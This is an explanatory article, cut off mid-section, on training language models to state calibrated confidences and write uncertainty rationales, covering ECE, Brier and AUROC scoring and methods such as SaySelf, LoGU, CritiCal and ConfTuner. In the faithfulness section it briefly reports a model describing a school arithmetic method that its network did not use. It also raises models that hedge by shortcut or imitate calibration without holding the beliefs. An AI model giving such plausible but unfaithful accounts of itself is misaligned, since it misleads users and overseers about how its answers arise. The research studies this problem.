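# Training language models to explain their uncertainty before stating a confidence

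## What is an uncertainty rationale, and how is confidence scored?

An *uncertainty rationale* is text that a large language model writes alongside an answer and a confidence (an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct). It explains what is uncertain and why. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones. Since 2022 researchers have trained models to state a confidence, and some have also trained them to write uncertainty rationales.

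Take the question of when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A model might reply in any of these forms:

- 1911.
- 1911. Confidence: 60%.
- 1911. Curie won two Nobel Prizes, and I may be confusing this one with her physics prize of 1903. Confidence: 60%.

The correct year is 1911, so all three replies are right. The bare answer gives a reader no reason to check it. The percentage gives a reason to check but doesn't show where to look. The rationale gives the rival year and a likely source of the confusion, which the reader could settle with one search. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a single number is not enough, since a model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the fact, and a useful hedge has to show the reader which.

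The "60%" is a *verbalized confidence*, a probability or score of being correct that the model writes in its output. It differs from the probabilities the network computes for each token. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty over wordings, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each one may get a low probability even if the claim itself is beyond doubt. Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably", but people interpret these very differently. In studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%.

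The 60% may reflect a real pattern in the model's behaviour. Chatbots usually generate text by sampling, drawing each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose 20 runs of the Curie question give 1911 twelve times and 1903 eight times. Those answers and their frequencies make up the model's *answer distribution* for that question. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) observe in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* that one piece of text can describe a whole distribution. In their example, the answer to a question about the main city of France gives Paris with 75% confidence and mentions Toulouse and Marseille as other possibilities. There are two ways to get such a description. In *sample and summarize*, someone draws several answers from the model and gives them back to it to summarize. In a *single-pass summary*,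 the model describes its possible answers in one generation, without sampling them first.

An uncertainty rationale explains what could make an answer wrong, whereas chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models write on the way to an answer, supports the answer. For example, a chain of thought might say that Curie shared the 1903 physics prize and won the chemistry prize later and alone, so the year is 1911. One output can contain both kinds of text. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write their reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence in separately marked parts. More reasoning does not by itself make a model express its doubts. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues cites several studies in which extended reasoning made models produce more false statements and decline fewer of the questions they should have declined.

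### Scoring the confidence on ten answers

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence. No finite set of answers can establish that, so researchers use approximate scores.

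Suppose three models answer the same ten questions. They all get the same six right and the same four wrong, and differ only in the confidence they state in each answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean absolute confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.95 on the six correct, 0.85 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
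| C | 0.8 on five (four correct), 0.4 on five (two correct) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Lower is better. Here there are ten bins of width 0.1. Model B's four wrong answers are in a bin with mean confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.85. The bin with its six correct answers has a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.37, while models A and C have an ECE of zero.

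*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model B ranks all 24 correctly and scores 1. Model C ranks 12 correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards, so it scores 17/24, or about 0.71. Model A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Yona and colleagues use a model like A in their 2026 paper to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A user of model A learns the average error rate but not which answers to doubt. A user of model B could separate all the right answers from the wrong ones with a threshold of 0.9, but anyone who read its confidences as probabilities of being correct would trust the wrong answers far too much.

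The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are again better. Lin and colleagues explain that it combines calibration error with sharpness, which is roughly how close the confidences are to 0 or 1. This is why model C beats model A although both have an ECE of zero. Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero.

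The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, the expected penalty for stating confidence q is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is smallest at q = 0.6. The absolute distance lacks this property. Its expected value is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.6 − 0.2q, which is smallest at q = 1, so it favours a claim of certainty. This is why *mean absolute confidence error*, the average of these distances without bins, ranks the overconfident model B first in the table. The paper on SaySelf, a 2024 training method, gives this formula under the name ECE.

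Published results show the same splits between AUROC and ECE. Damani and colleagues compared several ways of assigning confidence to the answers of one model, which got 63% of a set of multi-step questions right. Averaging the model's token probabilities over the answer gave the best AUROC, 0.72, but a very poor ECE of 0.36. A linear probe, a simple classifier that works from the network's internal activations, had a better ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55.

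The level of discrimination a model needs depends on how its confidence will be used. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut its error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. ECE also depends on how answers are binned, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas the closely related measure in Lin and colleagues uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

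### Three things a rationale might be true to

All of these scores use only the confidence number, not the claims in the text beside it. Researchers use "faithful" in several senses to describe such text. The Curie rationale could be faithful to the facts, to the model's answer distribution, or to the computation that produced the answer.

On the facts it does well: the answer is correct, and Curie did win the physics prize in 1903.

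*Distributional faithfulness* is how well a rationale conveys the model's own answer distribution, whether or not those answers are true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define a version of this for hedged answers. They sample 20 more answers and define the model's confidence as one minus the share that contradict the original, so eight contradictions give 0.6. A response loses points for any gap between this confidence and how decisive its wording sounds, whether it hedges too much or too little. By this standard the Curie rationale is faithful, since it states 60% and names 1903 as the alternative. If the same model had written that it had no real doubt about 1911, the rationale would have been unfaithful even though 1911 is correct. If a different model answered 1903 in 19 runs out of 20 and wrote that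 it was almost certain of 1903, its rationale would be faithful even though the answer is false. Longer rationales are harder to compare with the answer distribution because they can leave out an alternative or add one that the model never gives. Kirchhof and colleagues designed a metric called SelfReflect to detect both errors.

The rationale also includes a causal claim, that the model may be confusing two prizes, which twenty samples cannot confirm. The model might produce 1903 simply because that year appears more often near Curie's name in its training text. The rationale would then match the facts and the answer distribution but be wrong about how the model produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, as opposed to "plausible", meaning convincing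 to people.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of the gap. It traces how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network computes a rough total while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got there, Claude describes the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. This explanation is plausible, but it does not describe what the network did.

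Human approval can't show whether an explanation is faithful in this sense. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the better-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Testing faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

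Distributional faithfulness is easier to test, since anyone with access to the model can sample it again. Yona and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that it is also more attainable than reliable correctness, because it depends only on the model's own state, not on knowing whether that state matches the world. They also warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, without drawing on its own uncertainty. Good calibration would not rule this out. Lin and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, noting that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

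### From a number to an explanation

Researchers train models to express uncertainty partly because prompting them to do so doesn't work well enough. When Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models in 2024, the models wrote no hedges under ordinary instructions. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the faithfulness score to 0.70 at best, compared with 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain.

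*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce example outputs. It makes each token of an example more probable given the tokens before it, by minimizing a loss equal to the average of −log P(token | earlier tokens). *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) applies this loss to the answer and the statement of uncertainty, but not to the question.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own outputs instead of learning to copy supplied text. A reward function scores these outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues note that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident correct answer.

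Ulmer and colleagues found 53 publications on verbalized uncertainty, none from before 2022. That year, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a numerical confidence, using about 10,000 arithmetic questions and labelling each with the model's accuracy on that type of problem. The labels were crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplication. Even so, after training only on addition and subtraction, the model got a Brier score of 0.22 on a different set of questions with several correct answers, better than the 0.34 for a fixed guess. A year later, Zhang and colleagues replaced the number with a plain label. They checked which training questions a model already answered correctly, and added "I am sure" to those examples and "I am unsure" to the rest. One variant sorted the questions without an answer key, by how much ten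 sampled answers disagreed. SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) also started from disagreement among sampled answers, but used GPT-4 to turn it into a written explanation for the model to learn.

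## How is disagreement among sampled answers turned into a rationale?

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same set of sampled responses to produce both the confidence and the uncertainty rationale in each training record. The confidence came from the number of correct responses, and GPT-4 wrote the rationale by describing how the responses differed.

The 90,000 questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require a model to combine several facts. With 100 responses per question, there were nine million in total.

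### From 100 responses to one training record

The Howard Centre is a shopping centre in Welwyn Garden City, an English town that Ebenezer Howard founded in 1920. It features in a case in the paper by Xu and colleagues, but the question and numbers below are invented. Suppose the question is when Howard founded the town that contains the Howard Centre. The pipeline would handle it like this:

1. The model answers the question 100 times at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that makes its output more varied than usual. Each response contains some reasoning and an answer.
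2. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses with a similarity of at least 0.9 go into the same cluster. Here 62 responses give 1920, 30 give 1948 and 8 give 1903.
3. The pipeline keeps one response from each cluster, which leaves three.
4. It compares them with the dataset's reference answer and discards the question if none is correct. The 1920 response is correct, so this question stays.
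5. The confidence label is c = round(10 × size of the correct cluster / 100). For a cluster of 62 this is round(6.2), or 6.
6. GPT-4 compares the three responses and writes a summary, in the first person, of why the model is uncertain.

Both wrong years have some connection to the subject. The government designated Welwyn Garden City a new town in 1948, and 1903 is the founding year of Letchworth, the first garden city. The finished record might look like this:

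| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | When did Ebenezer Howard found the town that contains the Howard Centre? |
| Reasoning and answer | The Howard Centre is in Welwyn Garden City, which Howard founded in 1920. |
| Uncertainty rationale | I am unsure when Howard founded the town. I may be confusing this with 1948, when it became a new town, or with the founding of Letchworth in 1903. |
| Confidence | 6 |

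Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to produce the rest of the record from the question alone. Xu and colleagues' released code includes a second version of the data with confidences but no rationales, so other researchers can test what the rationales add.

### Where the record departs from the model's answers

The confidence in the record comes from counting sampled answers, and another model writes the rationale after reading a few of them. Both can misrepresent the answer distribution, but in different ways.

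The high sampling temperature affects both the confidence label and the rationale. The sampler applies a temperature T by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a temperature of 1.2 changes these to about 74%, 18% and 7%. In a one-token answer, that alone could lower the label from 8 to 7. In a longer response, the temperature affects every token, so a chain of reasoning has many chances to go wrong. The extra variety gives GPT-4 more to write about, but some of it comes from the temperature setting and would rarely appear in ordinary use.

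Clustering can also make the counts inaccurate. Embeddings capture the overall meaning of a text, so two long responses that differ only in a year may be similar enough to share a cluster. Two responses that reach 1920 by very different reasoning may be placed in different clusters, which would make the correct cluster too small and the confidence too low.

The record also pairs its confidence with the correct answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one. If 62 responses had given 1948 and only 30 had given 1920, the record would contain 1920 with a confidence of 3. The model might well still answer 1948 after training, and these records would contain no example of what confidence to give a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues address this in a later reinforcement learning stage that penalizes high confidence in wrong answers. A correct cluster of four responses or fewer gets a label of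 0, so the model learns to give a correct answer with zero confidence.

The filter keeps a question only if at least one of 100 sampled responses is correct. A question that the model gets right in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of staying in the data, while one it gets right in 0.1% of runs has about a 10% chance. The filter therefore mostly removes questions that the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. This is necessary because the label depends on a correct cluster. But these are also the questions on which a user would most want a model to admit that it has no idea, so the training data contain few examples of that admission.

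GPT-4's summary can also misrepresent how often each answer came up, because GPT-4 receives only one response per cluster. Unless the prompt also gives the cluster sizes, it doesn't show that 1948 came up almost four times as often as 1903, and clusters of 62, 30 and 8 look the same as clusters of 62, 37 and 1. The rationale might then present an error that occurred only once as a serious alternative. The confidence label doesn't help a reader distinguish the two cases, because it is 6 in both.

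Even with the sizes, the responses would show what varies but not why. The confusion the rationale describes is a guess, like the confusion of prizes in the Curie example. GPT-4 could also use its own knowledge of English towns to supply a reason that appears in none of the responses. Because the summary is in the first person, fine-tuning trains the smaller model to present GPT-4's guess as an account of itself.

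### Errors on which every sample agrees

Sampling can reveal doubt only if the answers vary. If the model had answered 1948 in all 100 runs, there would be a single cluster, and GPT-4 would have nothing to compare. The filter would then discard the question because the answer in that cluster is wrong.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat their errors. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, dropped one with a disputed answer, and then had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. Sonnet made eight errors and repeated two of them all three times.

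Meyer and colleagues stress that these numbers are very small. With nine errors, a standard 95% interval for DeepSeek's true share runs from about 19% to 73%. Three extra answers are also a weak test of unanimity. A mistake that a model makes in 80% of runs would appear in all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), whereas 100 samples would almost certainly include some disagreement. The share of errors with no disagreement for SaySelf to summarize is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest.

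Agreement also had a lower AUROC than stated confidence in the same experiment, which is another reason for caution about it. The share of extra answers that matched the original had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the confidence that the models stated alongside their answers. Part of the gap may arise because three extra answers allow only four possible agreement scores.

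Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic matching had rejected seven correct answers, some because a name was written slightly differently. SaySelf also compares answers with reference answers, and a matching mistake could give a record the wrong confidence score or remove a question the model had answered correctly.

Unanimous answers are common, at least when right and wrong answers are counted together. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from 16 models on three sets of factual questions. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters always gave the same answer on 7% of the questions, compared with 36% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Gemma 3 27B had the highest share, 71%. Larger models therefore often leave less disagreement for a rationale to describe. SaySelf's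 high temperature produces more disagreement, but the rationale then describes the model when it answers more randomly.

### Bringing in outside evidence

A fact-check can catch errors that the model makes every time. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used one to train models to mark doubtful facts in long answers such as biographies. A biography can mix dozens of true and false claims, so a single confidence for the whole text would be of little use to a reader.

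One method starts with a response from the model to be trained. GPT-4o splits the response into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, and checks each claim against passages from sources such as Wikipedia. It then rewrites refuted claims as statements of uncertainty. For example, a false date of birth becomes "I am not sure when [a person] was born." Finally, it joins the claims into a new response for the model to learn from.

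Too many doubts make a text tiresome to read, so Yang and colleagues set a target share of doubts, α. If a response has s supported and r refuted claims, the number of refuted claims they rewrite as doubts is the smaller of r and s × α/(1 − α). For a response with 12 supported claims, 10 refuted ones and a target of 20%, GPT-4o would turn three refuted claims into doubts and leave out the other seven, so three of the 15 claims in the new response would be doubts. Human raters found responses from a model trained with a 20% target the most helpful, and rated responses from a model trained with a 60% target lower on both helpfulness and fluency.

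Fine-tuning on these responses gets a model to express doubts, though not always about the right facts. For the next stage, Yang and colleagues therefore make bad examples by reversing the edit: they turn true claims into doubts and leave the false ones standing. They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the average number of claims per biography from the model Mistral-7B:

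| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 17.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Incorrect claims | 27.9 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Doubts | none counted | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Factual accuracy, without the doubts | 38.8% | 54.5% | 65.4% |

The trained model made about 21 fewer false claims and about five fewer true ones per biography. It left out many of the false claims without expressing doubt in their place, as one would expect from the training data.

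To check whether the doubts were justified, Yang and colleagues turned each one into a short question for the model and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. In Mistral's biographies, 81% of the doubts were justified, but on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics, only 55% were. The method also worked better with a model's own responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B on data built from Mistral's responses, the share of justified doubts after DPO fell by two to three percentage points on all three test sets. The gaps in different models' knowledge differ slightly, which supports SaySelf's choice to sample the model that it will train.

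LoGU shows where the doubt lies but not how confident the model is, and it names no rival answers or reasons for the doubt. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to get an explanation from a reference answer. The model answers a question once and states its confidence. GPT-4o then compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution and writes a critique of the stated confidence, which the model learns to reproduce. In one example, the model answers "no" with 50% confidence to a question whose correct answer is "yes". The critique cites the wrong conclusion and the signs of hesitation in the model's reasoning, and suggests lowering the confidence to about 20%.

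Zong and colleagues criticize SaySelf for the amount of computation its sampling takes and for training a model to imitate reference confidences. Their method needs only 2,000 questions with one response each. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, it lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.226 to 0.179. On single-fact multiple-choice questions, the error barely changed, from 0.195 to 0.194. In their method, GPT-4o is given the solution when it writes a critique, so it can find fault even with a step that the model would repeat in every run.

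A stronger model can also comment on a solution without a reference answer. Damani and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write uncertainty analyses, without confidences, for 500 mathematics solutions as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. Such an analysis can identify a specific weak step, which a comparison of final answers might miss. But it reflects DeepSeek-R1's assessment of one solution, and the smaller model might take the step it flags every time.

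### Staying closer to the samples

Other methods also sample answers but try to preserve more of the information in the samples. The simplest is to have the model summarize them. Kirchhof and colleagues gave models 10 or 20 of their own responses to summarize, including repeats, which showed how often each answer occurred. On their SelfReflect metric, where lower is better, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.091 with a single ordinary answer, 0.085 with a summary of 10 samples and 0.084 with a summary of 20. On a separate set of questions, the model's summaries scored 0.088 and human-written summaries scored 0.090, so a capable model may be able to summarize its own samples without GPT-4.

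Very small models need help, as the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gained nothing from seeing its own samples. Users also wait longer for a summary of 10 samples, which took 3.7 seconds on average across the models, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. Fine-tuning a model on such summaries so that it could write them without sampling first did not work on new questions.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, preserve the answer frequencies by training on every sampled answer. They draw 10 responses per question without altering the model's probabilities, and count how many of the other nine do not contradict each response. They use that share to choose a hedge for the response, such as "possible" or "very likely", based on studies of how people interpret these words.

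Suppose 10 responses to the Howard Centre question give 1920 six times, 1948 three times and 1903 once. Each 1920 response agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, and gets the hedge "likely". Each 1948 response agrees with two of the other nine (22%) and gets "unlikely". The 1903 response agrees with none and gets "impossible". All 10 go into the training data, so the trained model should still answer 1948 in about three runs out of ten, but it should now say that this answer is unlikely. This can produce odd responses. One trained model, asked about the director of *Two of Us*, named someone and said he was unlikely to be the director.

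The method needs no reference answers to filter the data, so it keeps questions that the model always gets wrong, but it can't detect those errors. If all 10 responses wrongly give 1948, each gets the hedge "certain", which is faithful to the answer distribution even though the answer is false. Eikema and colleagues measured the results with the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues, where 0.5 means that hedging bears no relation to the model's consistency. Training raised OLMo2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when they only prompted it to express uncertainty. Its accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. They built the training data from 5,654 questions, or about 57,000 responses, a tiny fraction of what SaySelf used. The reader gets only a hedge, with no rival answers or explanation.

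*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses sampled answers to measure entropy, a number that grows as answers spread more evenly over more alternatives. Clusters of 62, 30 and 8 have an entropy of 1.24 bits, whereas clusters of 62 and 38 have 0.96. SaySelf would label both with a 6. Entropy shows how the wrong answers are divided, but it does not identify them. The sampling prompt tells the model to give its best guess every time and not to express any uncertainty. This suits a method that measures disagreement, since a refusal would hide the answer the model would otherwise have given.

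*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (November 2026) trains a model to change the answer itself, giving less detail when it is less sure. It builds the training data from 20 sampled responses per question. For the Howard Centre question, a model could reply that Howard founded the town in the first half of the twentieth century, which is true and consistent with 1903, 1920 and 1948. But a reader who needs the exact year would not learn that 1920 was the model's most common answer, or that 1948 was the main alternative to check.

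## How is a model trained to write the rationale before the number?

In SaySelf's fine-tuning stage, the model learns to write each record in a fixed order: the reasoning and answer (s), then the uncertainty rationale (r), then the confidence (c). For a question q, Xu and colleagues maximize the sum

log P(s | q) + log P(r | s, q) + log P(c | s, r, q)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text. In the Howard Centre record, the terms work like this:

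- log P(s | q) rises as the model becomes more likely to answer the question with the reasoning that leads to 1920.
- log P(r | s, q) rises as it becomes more likely to follow that answer with the doubts about 1948 and 1903.
- log P(c | s, r, q) rises as it becomes more likely to write 6 after the question, the answer and those doubts.

The three terms add up to log P(s, r, c | q), the log probability of the whole record. Maximizing the sum is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the record as one piece of text, with the confidence of 6 treated like any other token.

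### What the order allows

A language model generates text from left to right, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it. Putting the confidence after the rationale lets the model give a lower number because it has just written that 1948 is a possible answer. If the confidence came first, the rationale could not change it, even if it raised a strong reason to doubt the answer.

A model that gives the number first has to work it out without the rationale's text to draw on. The order would make no difference if the model had learned the records perfectly. Because P(r | s, q) × P(c | s, r, q) equals P(c | s, q) × P(r | s, c, q), it would produce the same combinations of rationale and confidence either way.

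Some researchers have compared stating a confidence before and after the answer, which only indirectly tests where to put a rationale. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence was better calibrated after the answer in nearly all settings, though the gains were mostly modest, and largest in mathematics. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model they had trained to give its answer first. Across five sets of questions, its average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18 and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64 when they asked for the confidence first instead. Part of this difference may come from the unfamiliar format, since the original Llama model had an AUROC of about 0.59 in both orders.

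A model may also form its confidence before the rationale begins. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered and blocked signals inside language models to find where the number comes from. They found that the models gather information about confidence from the answer tokens, store it at the first position after the answer, and retrieve it when they write the number. If a model trained on SaySelf's records does the same, its number could bypass the rationale, even though writing the rationale first makes it possible for the number to depend on it.

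### One confidence token among many

Suppose the Howard Centre record has 60 tokens of reasoning and answer, 100 tokens of rationale and one token of confidence. The ordinary loss averages over all 161 tokens, so the rationale has 62% of the weight and the confidence 0.6%. Making every rationale token 2% more probable would reduce the loss about as much as raising the probability of the right confidence from 10% to 72%. Training can therefore reduce the loss a good deal by improving the wording of the rationales while the stated confidences stay poor.

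Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of this imbalance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on its own responses to mathematics questions, with a confidence at the end of each response. One version used the ordinary loss. Another took separate averages for the two parts of the response and weighted them equally:

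loss = 0.5 × (average loss on reasoning and answer tokens) + 0.5 × (average loss on confidence tokens)

The balanced loss lowered ECE from 0.28 to 0.17 and raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.77, with accuracy at 58% for both versions. Such a model's reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the imbalance between confidence tokens and other text is probably milder in SaySelf's shorter records. Accuracy fell to 44% when Wang and colleagues trained only on the confidence tokens, so leaving the other text out of the loss is not a solution.

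### Giving credit for a near miss

Even with more weight on the confidence, the ordinary loss doesn't account for how far a wrong number is from the label. If the label is 6, the loss on that token is −log P(6), which depends only on the probability of 6. A model that splits its probability evenly between 6 and 7 therefore has the same loss, 0.69, as one that splits it evenly between 6 and 0.

With enough data, a model could still learn that 6 and 7 are close, because similar questions would have those labels. *LoVeC* (2025), which studies confidence in long answers, gives an example where this did not happen. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's most probable confidence was a plausible 10, but 0 also ranked highly. Models trained with reinforcement learning ranked the numbers in a sensible order, such as 2, then 3, then 4.

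ConfTuner replaces the ordinary loss on the confidence with a Brier score. The model answers a question once, and the training code reads the probability qᵢ of each confidence token i, from 0 to N, at the point where the model would write its number. It then compares the answer with the reference and sets y to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "90%" and 0.3 to "20%". The loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2², or 0.58. If the model moves the 0.7 from "90%" to "80%", the loss falls to 0.46 because 80% is closer to the target of 0%.

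Li and colleagues prove that this score, like the ordinary Brier score, is proper. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to the answer's true chance of being correct. If that chance is two-thirds, the token is "67%".

This is why ConfTuner needs only one response per question and no confidence labels. A model trained with the ordinary loss could not learn to write "67%" from single outcomes. If the labels were "100%" for correct answers and "0%" for wrong ones, the model would learn to give those two tokens probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and would write "100%" whenever it chose the most probable token.

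Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and compared them with the same models trained on SaySelf's data. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other sets of questions:

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, SaySelf | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, original | AUROC, SaySelf | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
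| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

ConfTuner did better than SaySelf on every average, but the methods differ in more than their loss. ConfTuner trains on wrong answers as well as right ones, and SaySelf does not. Li and colleagues also used the same prompting strategy for all the trained models, and their prompt asks for one or two sentences and a confidence but doesn't ask for a rationale, so SaySelf may have done worse than it would in its own format.

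A proper score doesn't ensure good calibration in practice either. On HotpotQA, ConfTuner brought Llama's ECE down to 0.04, but Qwen's was still 0.42. Llama's average accuracy also fell by about two percentage points.

The Brier score applies only to the confidence number, so a model that writes rationales would still need the ordinary loss for its text. Li and colleagues combined the two losses for Llama, which otherwise sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

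### Low confidence, but only on correct answers

In SaySelf's fine-tuning data, the low confidences are all paired with correct answers. A model can learn from this data that some questions are harder than others, but it has no examples of a wrong answer getting a lower confidence than a right answer to the same question, so it may give both much the same confidence. This may help explain why, as Xu and colleagues remark, supervised fine-tuning tends to produce homogeneous confidence levels. The explanation is an inference from the data, not a finding by Xu and colleagues.

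A similar filter worked badly in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli sampled 10 answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B and turned the number of correct answers into a confidence label between 5% and 95%. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct. This left 1,107 questions, most with a label of 95%. After training, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

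Cacioli then put back the other 893 questions, with their wrong answers and mostly low labels, and AUROC rose to 0.77. With the same labels shuffled, AUROC was 0.50, so the gain did not come from practice with the format. But the model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Cacioli had not planned this second test and ran it on a single model. The test also restored wrong answers and low labels together, so it does not separate their effects. SaySelf's filter is looser and keeps many low labels, so it should do less damage.

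Wang and colleagues combine the success rate on a question with the outcome of each response:

confidence label = 0.5 × success rate + 0.5 × outcome

If the model answers the Howard Centre question correctly in 62% of runs, its correct responses get a confidence label of 0.81 and its wrong ones 0.31. The labels still average 0.62 across all responses. For wrong responses, the loss covers only the confidence tokens, so the model learns to assign these answers lower confidence without learning to produce them.

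To see what the wrong responses contributed, Wang and colleagues trained another version without them. Its ECE was 0.17, versus 0.14 for the full method, and its AUROC was 0.78, versus 0.80. The gain from including wrong responses is modest, and part of it may come from the labels, since this formula gives every correct response a label above 0.5.

They also rebuilt SaySelf's confidence labels for mathematics questions, using only correct responses, and trained Qwen3-8B on them without rationales. The AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for their own labels in the same test. The absence of wrong answers can't account for the whole gap, because the clustering had also given 22% of the correct responses a confidence of 0.1 or less, and the rebuilt version used 10 samples per question instead of 100.

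### Learning from critiques

CritiCal (Zong and colleagues) trains a model on GPT-4o's critiques of the model's stated confidence. It also covers wrong answers, since it uses whatever answer the model gives. SaySelf's input is the question alone, whereas CritiCal's also includes the model's answer and stated confidence. In the notation above, the model learns to maximize log P(critique | q, s, c). The explanation comes after the number, but it assesses whether the number is appropriate, too high or too low rather than justifying it.

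Zong and colleagues compared critiques with training on numbers alone. One set of targets was 100% for correct answers and 0% for wrong ones, and a softer set was 80% and 20%. These are the results on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA:

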